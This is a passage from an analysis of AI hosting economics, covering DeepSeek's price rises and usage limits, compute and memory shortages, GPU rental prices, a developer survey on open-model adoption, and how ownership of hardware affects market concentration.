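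The shortage became more convincing in November, when DeepSeek began to limit free use of its app, cutting some people off after less than two hours and blocking long conversations that had been idle for a few days. Yicai's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026) reports that the notices to users gave "insufficient computing power" as the reason. Some of these users said they would gladly pay, but DeepSeek has no subscription to sell them, and a company that mainly wanted money would have offered one. The service had also suffered at least five partial outages or faults since the start of October, including one that lasted five hours. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July that computing power was the real limit on his team.

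None of this shows that memory prices caused the rise. DeepSeek is short of accelerators, partly because of US export controls, and customers arrived faster than it could add machines. By October it had reportedly raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15 billion), which investors expect it to spend mostly on computing infrastructure.

### Whether other hosts undercut it

DeepSeek's price rise is a natural experiment for the hosting argument, because other hosts are free to sell the same models for less. In April, before the rise, Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* listed V4-Flash at $0.18 per million output tokens, against DeepSeek's $0.28. But Doubleword warned that it had little capacity for immediate answers, because it mainly sells work that customers can wait for.

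After DeepSeek raised its prices, at least two sellers raised theirs. CloudBase announced in its *Notice on DeepSeek-V4 Series Model Price Adjustment* (2026) that it would adopt DeepSeek's new prices, even for the remaining time on existing orders. APIYI (2026), which resells access to many models, went further and charged the peak price all day. APIYI said it sends requests to BytePlus and Alibaba Cloud, which cost more, when DeepSeek runs out of capacity, and that it makes no profit on those requests.

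Two sellers are a small sample, and neither is a good test of competition. APIYI mostly passes requests to DeepSeek, so it can't undercut its own supplier. Still, according to APIYI, when DeepSeek had too few machines, the spare ones belonged to ByteDance and Alibaba, two of China's largest technology companies, which charged more.

The price rise also weakened the pressure that V4-Flash puts on closed companies. Even off-peak, V4-Flash costs $0.66 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's successor to GPT-5.6 Luna costs $0.50. DeepSeek's traffic kept growing despite the rise, which suggests that either customers think its models are worth the price or other hosts are selling them for less. OpenRouter ranks models rather than hosts, so its ranking doesn't show which explanation is right.

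### The largest companies pay too, and collect rent

High memory prices affect the large cloud companies too. TrendForce forecasts that memory will rise from 47% of their capital spending in 2026 to 68% in 2027, which would leave them about 9% less to spend on everything else. That would be bad for hosts, because the large cloud companies own much of the hardware that hosts rent. But Nvidia's forecast is hard to reconcile with this. Kress raised the company's forecast for revenue growth in its next financial year, which covers most of 2027, from 70% to about 75%. Data-centre revenue in its latest quarter was $107.6 billion, according to NVIDIA, up 110% on the year before. The two forecasts may conflict less than they seem to, because TrendForce may count the HBM inside Nvidia's chips as memory, and Nvidia has many other customers. Even so, Nvidia doesn't seem to expect its biggest customers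 to cut back on accelerators.

Nvidia is also reserving memory. Its purchase commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, mostly because of multiyear memory contracts.

The cloud companies can recover some of the cost from their customers, including companies that host open models. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, found in July that Google's list price for an H100 was about $11.06 an hour, while the cheapest sellers charged under $1.50. Large customers negotiate discounts, but a small host that needs a machine today may have to pay close to the list price. In the spring, some customers were paying Amazon $14 an hour for a B200.

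H100 rents have risen because customers have no better alternative. The owners' costs have hardly changed, since the machines mostly contain memory that Nvidia bought before the shortage. SemiAnalysis names the owners of large numbers of H100s among the clearest winners, along with those whose contracts end soon enough to renew at the new price. Those owners include the large cloud companies, some of which, such as Google and Amazon, also sell AI models that compete with the ones their customers host. But a neocloud with a warehouse of H100s and a host that bought its own machines in 2024 gain in the same way, so owning old hardware protects a company at least as well as being large does.

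OpenAI and Anthropic also rent much of their computing power, so rising rents increase their costs. Their long contracts delay the increase, which would give them an advantage over a host whose one-year lease is about to expire.

### Why developers don't put open models to work

Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed developers this year and found that open models reach production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. If hosting were working well, one would expect developers to use both in finished products about equally often.

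Among developers, 79% use an open model and 71% use a closed one. Half use both, which matters for leverage because they can move work between the two fairly easily.

Mozilla attributes the production gap to tooling, meaning the software and support that people need to deploy and maintain a model, but this isn't obvious from its own table of obstacles. High infrastructure or computing costs were the most common obstacle, named by 27% of 1,411 respondents, followed by security and compliance concerns (26%), maintenance (24%), the complexity of deployment (23%) and a lack of specialised support (22%). With a sample of this size, differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

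Respondents could name several obstacles, and Mozilla divides the practical difficulties among many answers but gives cost only one. More people therefore probably named at least one practical difficulty than named cost, which supports Mozilla's case. Two other findings support it better. Developers at larger companies get closed models into production more often than those at small ones, but do no better with open models. If money were the problem, the larger companies should have an advantage. Also, people who gave up on open models name cost about as often as those who still use them, but name operational problems more often.

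Both arguments are reasonable evidence that tooling matters, but neither rules out cost. A large company may still refuse to give one project a cluster of accelerators, and its security rules are usually stricter, which could offset its bigger budget. The second argument compares only people who started using open models, so it misses anyone who saw the price of the hardware and never began. Cost can also hold back those who stay and those who leave equally. "Complexity of deployment, hosting, or scaling" might even include the trouble of finding machines to rent. Mozilla builds open-source AI tools, so a shortage of good tools is also the explanation that best suits its interests.

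The regional figures suggest that hardware matters more in some places than in others. In Greater China, where accelerators are hardest to get, cost was the most commonly named obstacle at 29%, eight points ahead of the next. In Western Europe and Israel, maintenance and deployment came slightly ahead of cost, and in South Asia security was far ahead at 39%. The Chinese sample has only 206 people, so the evidence is weak. A single survey also can't show whether the shortage has made anything worse. To find out, Mozilla would need to ask the same question next year and check whether the share naming cost had moved with rental prices.

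### Counting owners instead of hosts

A customer who sees eight companies selling the same open model will think the market is competitive. But suppose that five of the eight rent their machines from one cloud company, two rent from another and one owns its own, and that all eight are the same size. A common measure of concentration adds up the squares of the market shares, and a monopoly scores 10,000. Counting hosts gives 8 × 12.5² = 1,250. Counting the owners of the machines gives:

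*62.5² + 25² + 12.5² = about 4,700*

A cloud company that leases machines to five competitors could raise all their costs at once, or refuse to renew their leases when it needs the machines for its own models.

Nobody has published the figures needed for this calculation in the real market. Fireworks, for example, doesn't name its suppliers in its funding announcement. The 75 providers on Sarı's list are a good sign, because they show that a host can rent from many companies, but a tiny provider counts as much as Amazon on that list. Hosts would look much more like independent competitors if they disclosed who owns their machines and the owners turned out to be many different companies, or the hosts themselves.

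Prices would be a more direct test. When a developer raises the price of its open model, independent hosts should hold theirs down and win customers, as long as their own costs haven't risen. A daily record of each host's price for V4-Pro and share of its traffic from August onwards would show whether that happened. If nearly all of them moved to DeepSeek's price within days, as CloudBase did, then either DeepSeek sets the price and the hosts only resell the model, or a common shortage of machines prevents any of them from taking on more customers.

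If a new host without a credit rating could rent a few hundred accelerators for a year at close to the going rate, that would be good evidence that newcomers can still enter the market. This was nearly impossible in March. The October listings suggest it has become easier, but a few dozen offers of an older chip provide far less capacity than a host would need to take over the customers of a large closed provider.

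Even hosts that don't rely on the large cloud companies would mostly still depend on Nvidia, which decides whose orders ship first and has invested in Fireworks. Nvidia has a reason to keep hosts in business, because each buyer has less power to bargain over chip prices when there are many buyers. But it has also backed OpenAI with its own credit, so if OpenAI struggles to pay its rent, Nvidia will have a financial interest in OpenAI doing well against the hosts.
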